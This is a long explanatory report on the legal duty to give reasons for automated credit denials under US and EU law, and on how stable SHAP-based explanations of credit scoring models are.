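# Explaining Automated Credit Denials: Legal Duties and the Stability of the Reasons Given

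## How does a lender score an application, and what is an explanation of a score?

US law requires a lender that denies credit to state its main reasons, and EU law gives applicants rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. For decades lenders have relied on statistical models that estimate how likely an applicant is to default. With older models, staff could read the reasons for a denial off a table of points, but many newer models have no such table. A lender that uses one of these runs a second calculation to find out what drove the score, and takes its reasons from the result. Experiments on credit data show that this second calculation can produce different reasons for the same denial.

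### From credit file to denial

A hypothetical applicant for a credit card has held their oldest account for two years, has balances at 85 percent of the limits on existing cards, and has some recent payments overdue. The lender gets this record from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's borrowing. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up in discussion with a group of banks, lists what scoring models usually take from such a record: payment history, the share of available credit in use (credit utilization), the length of the credit history, the mix of account types, and recent applications for new credit.

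Developers fit the model to the records of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted. The model then converts a new applicant's record into one number used to rank applicants by risk. This number may be an estimated probability of default or a score such as FICO or VantageScore, two widely used US scores that run from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The lender then sets one or more cutoffs. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely.

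Suppose the lender declines anyone whose estimated default risk exceeds 10 percent, and the model estimates this applicant's risk at 20 percent. The lender declines the application based on the score alone. (Real lenders often add fixed rules or a human review, so a reason can also come from outside the model.) The lender must then explain why the estimate was 20 percent rather than 10 percent or less. This is different from, and much easier than, establishing whether overdue payments and nearly full cards would cause this applicant to default.

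Credit models usually calculate in log-odds. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a rise in risk from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 (from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80) and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. The invented applicant therefore missed the cutoff by 0.81, and an explanation of the denial has to divide that 0.81 among the items in the file.

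### Scorecards and more complex models

Lenders traditionally score applications with a scorecard. Its developer sorts each factor into bands, fits a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted inputs to give log-odds), and converts the result into points for each band, such as a clean payment record or credit utilization between 80 and 90 percent. The score is the sum of the points for the applicant's bands. If the applicant's utilization band is worth 15 points and the best band is worth 60, the applicant loses 45 points on utilization, regardless of what else is in the file. The lender ranks these losses and gives the largest as the reasons for a denial.

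Scoring each item the same way, whatever else is in the file, is also a weakness of scorecards. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a scorecard assigns 85 percent utilization the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts. Default risk rarely follows such a simple pattern. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a recent missed payment on a card the borrower hardly uses may be a much weaker warning than one on a card in constant use. People who almost never use credit may also be riskier than people with average utilization. Scorecard developers can capture some of these patterns by splitting applicants into groups and building a separate scorecard for each, but they do much of this by hand, and most use fewer than a dozen groups.

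Machine-learning methods search for such combinations automatically. A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of yes-or-no splits (is utilization above 60 percent? was any payment late in the past six months?) and ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, a common program for this, can generate thousands of trees. Because the splits are nested, the effect of high utilization depends on which branch the applicant has already gone down. Neural networks also capture combinations, by mixing the inputs into intermediate quantities and then mixing those again. In both kinds of model, the effect of utilization depends on the rest of the applicant's file, so it varies between applicants and can't be listed as a fixed deduction such as "utilization, minus 45 points".

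The difference in readability between scorecards and tree-based models can be exaggerated. Many lenders limit the depth of their trees, or force estimated risk to move in one direction as an input rises, and some of the resulting models are fairly readable. Scorecards can also be hard to interpret. FinRegLab describes developers who have four overlapping measures of a borrower's card limits and keep two of them, without really understanding what risk each one captures.

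It is hard to tell how many lenders have moved to the newer models, partly because surveys differ on what counts as adoption. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 54 percent of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide had AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. The sample was not limited to lenders, and a pilot may never be used on a real application.

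Figures from the European Central Bank suggest a much lower share. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 banks, of which 10 used AI for credit scoring. Those 10 made up about 67 percent of the large banks that reported such use in production, which implies roughly 15 such banks in total. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the ECB's 2024 data covered 110 large banks, so the share would be around one in seven. They also report that the share rose between 2023 and 2024. The banks in the workshops mostly used tree-based models, often alongside older tools, and left the decision to staff except on some small retail loans.

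The *Special topic* on artificial intelligence from the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, reports that most EU banks use AI in areas that include credit scoring. But it counts regression as AI, so an ordinary scorecard might qualify. FinRegLab reports that US banks adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago and have moved more slowly in underwriting, though some have begun to adapt their compliance practices to machine learning. The ECB's figure is probably the best guide to large European banks, and it describes a minority practice that is growing.

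### What a feature attribution is

A lender that does use such a model usually takes its reasons from a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input (or "feature") contributed to one output of the model. For the invented applicant, the contributions in log-odds might be: overdue payments 0.42, utilization 0.24, short credit history 0.13, recent applications for credit 0.12, and mix of accounts −0.10. The minus sign marks a factor in the applicant's favor. The contributions add up to 0.81, which is the entire shortfall.

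The model takes in a complete record and returns one estimate. It does not store attributions, so the lender's software has to compute them. The software typically runs the model many times on altered versions of the record and uses the changes in output to work out how much to credit to each input.

That step involves choices that the model does not determine. A much simpler model might add nothing for high utilization alone, nothing for overdue payments alone, and 0.81 for the two together. Lowering the utilization would remove the whole 0.81, and so would clearing the overdue payments. If each factor is credited with the full amount, the contributions add up to 1.62, twice what there is to explain, so some rule has to divide the 0.81 between them. The most common rule uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Here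 it assigns 0.405 to each. Most of the experiments on credit data use SHAP, the family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's predictions.

The software also needs replacement values for the parts of the record it alters. If it lowers the utilization, for example, someone has to decide how low. The record or group of records that supplies these values is called the reference. When the reference is a group, researchers often call it background data.

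Because the attribution is a separate calculation, it can misdescribe the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how correctly an explanation describes what the model did with a given input, and they treat an explanation as a testable claim. An attribution implies predictions about how the output will change when the inputs change, which can be tested by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. An attribution that assigns a large contribution to an input the model never uses is plainly wrong. Most cases are less clear, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

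### Four kinds of stability

Stability, a separate property, is the degree to which the stated reasons stay the same when something that should not matter changes. Researchers have changed at least four different things, so calling reasons stable means little without saying which one changed.

Even rerunning the same calculation on the same model and applicant can change the explanation, because the software often estimates Shapley values from random samples. Exact values require the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with an applicant, "Alice", whom a model trained on a German credit dataset turns down with high confidence. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the next ranks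 savings, checking account status and credit history highest, with no overlap. The example is an illustration and does not show how often the top reasons change completely.

The lender may also retrain the model. Banks normally keep a credit model fixed while it is in use and replace it from time to time with a newly trained version. The March version might reject an applicant mainly for high utilization, and an equally accurate April version might reject the same applicant mainly for a short credit history. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of different but equally good models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their ranks, while those in the middle often moved.

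A third test keeps the model fixed and changes the applicant's file very slightly. For example, a lender declines two people whose files are identical except that one owes $20 more on a card. If one notice lists overdue payments first and the other lists utilization first, the lender will struggle to explain why a $20 difference changed the first reason given.

The remaining kind involves a change in the attribution method or the reference. Sudjianto and Burakov use simulated credit data to describe an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53 percent utilization. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, delinquency accounts for the largest part of the score gap. Compared with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilization of 27 percent, revolving credit (card balances and limits) accounts for the largest part. The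 file and the model are the same in both comparisons. Whether this counts as instability is debatable, since the comparisons measure different gaps and both results may be correct. But the leading reason given to the applicant would depend on which comparison the lender picked.

Stability and faithfulness are separate properties, and an explanation method can have either without the other. A procedure that put "late payments" on every notice would be stable but often false. A noisy estimate can stay close to the correct values and still rank a different feature first from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues tested a remedy for instability that condenses the background data into a set of cluster averages. Reruns then agree much more closely, but the top-ranked features frequently differ from those that the full background data produce. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error,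 because a condensed reference is a different comparison with its own correct answer. Still, a lender that checked only whether its reruns agreed would not notice the difference. An explanation that is both stable and faithful could also leave open whether the reason is lawful, which depends on what the law requires the lender to state.

### A few reasons out of many numbers

The applicant never sees the attribution, only a notice that lists a handful of reasons in words. Credit models have at least dozens of inputs, and sometimes thousands, so the lender has to rank the inputs by their attribution values and decide how many to report.

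If the notice to the invented applicant has room for three reasons, it lists overdue payments (0.42), utilization (0.24) and short credit history (0.13), which is just above recent applications (0.12). A small change in the figures would not displace the first two. But if the calculation were rerun and the figures for short credit history and recent applications swapped, the third reason would become recent applications, even though each figure had changed by only 0.01, the total was still 0.81 and the applicant was still over the cutoff.

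Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Attributions from repeated runs were close together by a standard measure of distance, but the top three features often changed, which is consistent with many features contributing almost equally. The Taiwanese result, from a single dataset, suggests that retraining may also affect the features near the cutoff, since inputs of middling strength are the most likely to be there. The change matters to applicants because someone told that their credit history is too short can only wait, while someone told that they have made too many recent applications can stop applying.

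## What must a US lender tell an applicant it turns down?

A rejected applicant's right to reasons comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age, and income from public assistance, and gave applicants the right to learn why a lender had turned them down. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, took it over in 2011. The CFPB gives most of this history in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), its latest amendments to the regulation. Section 1002.9 covers notices, and its official comments give guidance on choosing reasons.

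### Who gets a notice, and when

The duty covers credit for businesses as well as consumers, but a business with revenue above $1 million in the previous year gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days, according to the regulation as reproduced on BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff.

A lender must give notice when it takes adverse action. Regulation B uses the term for refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, and for refusing to raise a limit when a customer has applied for an increase. The term also covers closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the lender does the same to nearly all accounts of that type. If the lender offers a smaller loan instead and the applicant takes it, there is no adverse action. A rejection can count as adverse action even before anyone has filled in a form. *Comment for 1002.9*,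 the CFPB's collection of official comments on that section of the regulation, gives the example of a lender that tells a person it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. That lender has denied an application and must give notice.

The lender must respond within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If the application lacks information that the lender needs to decide and the applicant could supply, the lender may deny it as incomplete. If the lender had enough information to decide, it must give the actual reasons and can't cite "incomplete application" as one of them.

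The notice must state the action taken, name the lender and its federal regulator, and describe ECOA's ban on discrimination. According to the regulatory text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can either give its specific reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have a right to them. If an applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30 days.

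A lender that waits for the applicant's request may therefore send its reasons three months after the notice. The delay doesn't change the reasons if the lender saved them on the day of the decision. But if it runs the attribution only on request, it may have retrained the model by then, and even with the same model, the ranking of factors can differ between runs.

### The official comments on choosing reasons

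Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, by the law firm WBK. According to the text on BankersOnline, it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or policies, or failed to reach a qualifying score. So the lender in the running example has to tell the applicant what raised the estimated risk of default to 20 percent, not just that the estimate was above its 10 percent cutoff.

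Of the nine official comments on this requirement, comment 2 is probably the most important for automated lending. Under it, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under comment 4, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For example, it can't cite low income if the model had no income input, or replace overdue payments with a reason that is easier to discuss. The lender must disclose a factor that was a reason for the denial even if the applicant finds it puzzling. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". Under comment 8, a lender that automatically rejects applicants because of a specific factor, such as a bankruptcy, must name that factor.

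Comments 2 and 4 together require something close to what researchers call faithfulness. None of the nine comments deals with stability.

In Comment 1, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. This can conflict with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. If ten of a model's inputs contribute about equally to a denial, the lender must either decide that only some of them are "principal", a word that Regulation B does not define, or send a list that the CFPB considers too long. Only four factors count against the invented applicant, so a notice can list them all, including both short credit history (0.13) and recent applications (0.12), and it hardly matters which ranks higher. Real files with dozens of inputs will seldom have so few adverse factors.

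Under comment 3, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The direction is obvious for many factors, such as overdue payments. It is less clear for credit utilization because very low use can also count against someone, so an applicant who reads only "credit utilization" may not know whether to borrow less or more.

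Comment 5 deals with how to select the reasons, and it does not prescribe a method. It gives two examples, both of which start from the applicant's score on each factor:

- Compare each factor score with the average among applicants whose total score was at or just above the minimum passing score, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.
- Make the same comparison with the average among all applicants.

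The lender can calculate these averages while developing or using the system. It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. So Regulation B largely lets the lender choose the reference, and two lenders with identical models could lawfully compare the same applicant with different people.

Both examples assume that each factor has its own score. A boosted-tree model has no such scores until someone computes an attribution, so it is hard to say what "substantially similar" means for it. In *Innovation spotlight*, a 2020 blog post, the CFPB acknowledged that the examples date from 1982 and that there may be uncertainty about applying them to current models and explanation methods. It has not updated them since.

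When a person decides without a scoring system, Comment 6 says the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. When a lender combines scoring with human judgment, Comment 7 says the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then said no, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored some of the same items. If the lender sends applicants with middling scores to a person for review and the reviewer denies the application, the reasons must come from both stages, so an attribution of the model's score would supply only some of them. The advice against giving more than four reasons applies to the combined list.

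### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Comment 9 covers a second federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the use of their reports. The FCRA requires a lender to tell the applicant if it based a denial even partly on information from outside the application and its own files. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and its "key factors", which the FCRA defines as the elements that lowered that individual's score, listed in order of importance. The lender discloses up to four key factors, or up to five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The applicant also learns which bureau supplied the report, and has the right to a free copy and to dispute errors in it.

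The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the reasons for a denial, which ECOA requires the lender to disclose. Suppose a lender buys a credit score and feeds it into its own model along with the applicant's income and debts. The key factors might be high utilization and a short credit history, even though the lender turned the applicant down mainly because the debts were too large for the income. The notice has to include both lists. The CFPB states in comment 9 that disclosing the key factors "does not satisfy the ECOA requirement to disclose specific reasons". Telling the applicant that the lender obtained and used a credit report doesn't satisfy it either. If the lender denied the application because of delinquent debts on the credit report, the notice has to name the delinquent debts.

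The distinction also affects who is responsible for unstable reasons. A lender that buys a score normally receives the key factors with it, so the company that produced the score chose how to compute them. Under ECOA, the lender must determine its own reasons. Order also matters more for key factors, because the FCRA requires a ranking and Regulation B does not. If two factors swap places but both stay on the list, the key-factor disclosure changes but the content of the ECOA statement stays the same.

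### What the reasons are for

In its 2020 post, the CFPB gave three purposes for these notices: preventing discrimination, improving accuracy and educating applicants.

The duty to explain a denial discourages discrimination because a lender that must put its reasons in writing leaves evidence. A rejected applicant, or a regulator with thousands of notices, can check whether the lender approved other people with the same stated problem. This works only if the reasons are true, since a lender that can pick any plausible reason can hide the real one.

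Accuracy here means the accuracy of the applicant's data. Someone who has never missed a payment but receives a notice listing overdue payments has good reason to suspect a mistake in the credit report or a mix-up with another person's file. A vaguer phrase such as "credit history" would make the error much harder to spot. If the wrong entry affected the score but ranked fifth, a notice with four reasons wouldn't mention it. Unstable rankings are a particular problem for catching such errors, because whether the applicant hears about the wrong entry could depend on which run of the software produced the notice.

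Regulation B does least well at education, which means teaching applicants what to change before they apply again. The lender doesn't have to say in which direction a factor counted, how far short the applicant fell, or whether changing that factor would lead to approval. For example, a lender can lawfully give "age of automobile" as a reason, which tells the applicant very little about how to get a loan.

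### The CFPB's position since 2020

The CFPB has changed its tone on complex models several times, while the notice rules have stayed the same.

In a 2020 post, the CFPB worried that legal uncertainty might be slowing the adoption of AI in lending, and it stressed the rules' "built-in flexibility". Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted, or how it relates to creditworthiness, which the CFPB thought could help where a model relies on relationships that are not intuitive. They also do not have to use any particular list of reasons. The CFPB invited lenders to work with it on the unsettled questions of how to determine the principal reasons, how accurate the explanation methods are, and how to put the results into words that consumers understand. It also pointed to two of its programs that could give lenders legal protection while they tested new kinds of disclosure.

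On May 26, 2022, the CFPB took a much stricter position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of a series of statements telling the agencies that enforce consumer finance law how the CFPB interprets that law. The circular says lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A footnote adds that explanation methods applied after the fact, which include SHAP, only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB also added a notice to the top of its 2020 post, saying that the post was incomplete and that the law does not permit lenders to use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons.

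*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covers the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for denial. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not tick the nearest item if it does not accurately and specifically describe the actual reason. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet this standard.

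Neither circular added much to the regulation. Comment 2 already required accuracy. In 2020 the CFPB had also written that lenders must accurately describe the factors they used even when the sample forms don't list them, though at the time it presented this as a freedom. The clearest addition was the footnote about validation, since no official comment deals with explanation software.

On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. It gave three reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where that guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement and so had less use for guidance. It also did not think anyone had relied on these documents enough to justify keeping them. The CFPB complained generally that much past guidance departed from the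 statutes, but it did not argue that either circular misread ECOA. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing which documents to keep.

The withdrawal changes a lender's legal duties very little, because it did not include the statute, section 1002.9 or the official comments. Section 1002.9 has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain, so a court could reach the conclusion of Circular 2022-03 without relying on it. The comments also have a legal effect that the circulars lacked, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejects it.

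The CFPB wrote that it would give low priority to pursuing companies that don't conform to the withdrawn guidance, and that it would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require. But federal bank regulators share its authority over banks, state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and applicants can sue. The loss of the validation footnote may also matter in a dispute. A lender probably can't know that its reasons are accurate without checking the method that produced them, but its lawyers can now argue about how much checking is enough without a current CFPB statement against them.

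### The 2026 amendments

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself. After receiving about 64,500 comments, it published the final rule on April 22, 2026, unchanged from its November 2025 proposal. The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's review for Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

The largest change was removing the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice that was neutral on its face could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group much more than others and the lender could not justify it. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for something like race. It also narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programs that for-profit companies design for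 disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB's rule did not amend Section 1002.9 or its comments. A revised comment on the special lending programs repeats that a lender must notify rejected applicants "as required by § 1002.9". In its estimate of paperwork costs, the CFPB determined that the rule created no new or revised disclosure requirements. Lenders must therefore give rejected applicants the same reasons as before July 2026.

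The amendments do reduce what an applicant can do with those reasons. Suppose notices show that a lender often turns people down because of the type of store where they shop, and that this affects one ethnic group far more than others. Before, that pattern could have supported a claim under the effects test. Under the amended regulation, someone would have to show that the lender meant to disadvantage the group. (Mortgage applicants have another route, because the Supreme Court has recognized claims based on unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act.)

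Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the rule on May 27, 2026, arguing that the CFPB had no authority to remove the effects test. They did not ask the judge to block the rule during the case, so it remains in force. Written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. The suit concerns discrimination and the lending programs, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not change the rules on giving reasons for a denial.

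### State laws on automated decisions

On January 1, 2027, Colorado and California will each add duties that focus on the automated system and how the company used it, rather than on the principal reasons for a denial.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes duties on a company when an automated system "materially influences" an important decision, including one about lending. Its definition of such a system includes technology that uses personal data to compute a score, so it probably covers many ordinary scorecards as well as machine learning.

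If the decision goes against the consumer, the company has 30 days to give a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, developer and version number (if any), and the types and sources of personal data used. The consumer can ask how to correct wrong data, though predictions and scores are not open to correction. The consumer can also ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

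That list doesn't include a statement of principal reasons. The closest requirement is that the human reviewer have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, but the company doesn't have to tell the consumer those factors. An applicant who gets different reasons from the same lender in March and April could use the version number to find out whether the lender had changed its model in between. Companies must also keep records for at least three years to show that they complied, and these may include version numbers and logs of changes.

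According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's (2026) reading of the law, lenders can meet their federal and state duties with one notice if it is a proper federal notice that also includes the required information about the automated system. A standard ECOA notice would normally not be enough, because it would leave out the system's role and the consumer's rights under Colorado law.

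It is less clear when Colorado can enforce any of this. The state attorney general has to write detailed rules and published an interim draft on October 6, 2026, with a public hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at the start. The AI company xAI has also sued, originally to challenge the 2024 law. LawFuel (2026) reported in June that a court stay on enforcement also covers the new law, and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will file once the rules are final. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described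 enforcement as still suspended in early October. The duties will probably begin on January 1, and enforcement later.

California's rules come closer to a right to an explanation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information, including the parameters it used and the output it produced. But the rules apply only where a company uses the output without human involvement, so they don't apply to a lender if a trained employee with authority to change the result actually reviews each decision. The California privacy act underlying the rules also exempts personal information that the FCRA or the federal financial privacy law already covers. That exemption probably covers most of the information a lender uses to score an application, so rejected applicants in California would get reasons mainly through ECOA and the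 FCRA.

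## What must a lender in the EU explain about an automated credit decision?

One regulation covers most denials in the US, but an applicant in the EU may have rights under three overlapping laws: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act deals most directly with scoring models, but its main duties for them don't start until December 2027, so applicants depend on the other two laws until then.

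### Why credit scoring is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heavier duties on high-risk systems. Under point 5(b) of Annex III, these include AI intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings) or establish their credit score. The point therefore covers a model that scores self-employed people but not one that scores only companies. According to Recital 58, these systems are classed as high-risk because a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and because a model may repeat past discrimination.

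For some other uses in Annex III, a developer can argue that its system performs only a minor task and poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) rules out this argument for any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so developers of credit scoring systems cannot use this argument.

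The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of systems that point 5(b) does and doesn't cover. A score based on payment behavior and income is high-risk if it supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage, even when a person makes the decision. A credit bureau's score that other companies use is also high-risk. Systems for personalized marketing, valuing collateral or handling complaints after a decision are outside point 5(b), as long as they don't also assess creditworthiness. A lender might argue that a separate program for computing the reasons after a denial is outside it too, by analogy with complaint handling. The argument would be weaker if the program came as part of the scoring system.

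Point 5(b) exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, so a lender could not avoid the rules by adding a fraud check to its credit model. Systems for detecting money laundering are normally outside point 5(b) too, unless the lender also intends to use them to assess creditworthiness.

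Whether the AI Act covers a traditional scorecard is less certain, because the Act applies only to AI systems. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some well-established methods and mention logistic regression, the formula behind most scorecards. But that passage is about speeding up mathematical optimization, and it is unclear whether it exempts a model that scores people.

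### What the provider owes the lender

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If a lender buys a scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties. A lender can also become the provider of a system it bought by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

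Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, here the lender, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could rely on "where applicable" to argue that its system has no such ability, but it would still have to give the lender enough information to interpret a score. Article 13 does not entitle applicants to see the instructions.

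Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Staff must be able to understand its limitations, avoid relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" that staff may use, and feature attributions are an obvious candidate. A loan officer who sees that recent overdue payments account for half the invented applicant's shortfall could check whether the bureau recorded those payments correctly before confirming the denial.

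Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects for as long as it is in use. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The article covers the system's performance and does not mention explanations.

### What the lender owes as deployer

Article 26 requires the lender to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent and trained staff, and monitor how the system works. The lender must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or for as long as other law requires. Those logs could help a lender reconstruct a score when an applicant asks about it later, although Article 26 doesn't require the lender to save the attribution.

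The lender must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. This notice only discloses that the system is being used, so an applicant who wants to know why they were denied credit has to request an explanation under Article 86.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires the lender to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies are exempt, but not those that score people's creditworthiness. The lender must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the supervisory authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the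 lender reuse parts of its existing GDPR impact assessment. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire template.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives the applicant a right against the lender. The European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces the text as of July 27, 2026. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, so this condition depends partly on the applicant's own view. Someone denied a loan could cite the right to non-discrimination or to data protection.

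The applicant can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the invented applicant, a lender could explain the system's role by saying that it rejects everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 10 percent, that the model estimated 20 percent, and that no one reviewed the result. Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", so it is open to interpretation whether they include the overdue payments and nearly full cards behind the 20 percent estimate, though an explanation without them would hardly be meaningful to the applicant. The article also sets no deadline for answering.

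BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, campaigned for the right to explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a lender would have to disclose the factors behind the score, because an applicant can't dispute a wrong entry without knowing that it affected the score.

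Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that the article may have limited practical effect because it is "in the shadow" of the GDPR. The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive covers most ordinary consumer loans. Article 86 would therefore matter most where neither applies, such as when a bank employee uses a model to help decide on a mortgage or a loan to a sole trader.

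Article 86 may also leave a gap when a lender buys scores from a credit bureau. The Commission's examples treat the bureau as the deployer and the lender as a third party that uses the score. But Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", and here the lender takes the decision. A literal reading would give the applicant no right against either company. A court could avoid that result by treating the lender as a deployer too, or by treating the score itself as a decision, as the EU's highest court has done under the GDPR.

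The AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching several duties, including a deployer's duties under Article 26. The fine does not cover the duty to explain a decision under Article 86, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

### When the AI Act duties start

All these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14, 15, 26 and 27, to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Lawmakers did this mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities.

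Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX of the AI Act, and the amendments didn't mention it. The Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, so on a literal reading the right has applied since then.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. So there may legally be no high-risk credit scoring systems to which the right could apply until December 2027. Article 86 refers to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and without Article 6(2) nothing on that list has high-risk status. This weakens any argument by an applicant that Article 86 doesn't need Article 6(2) because it refers to Annex III directly.

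The amended Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle for the applicant. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules begin to apply on December 2, 2027, the AI Act applies to its "operators", which include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every scoring system that lenders use today predates the rules, so on this wording a lender does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86 for any of them. The right was therefore probably not formally postponed, but it has almost nothing to apply to before that date. No court has ruled on the point.

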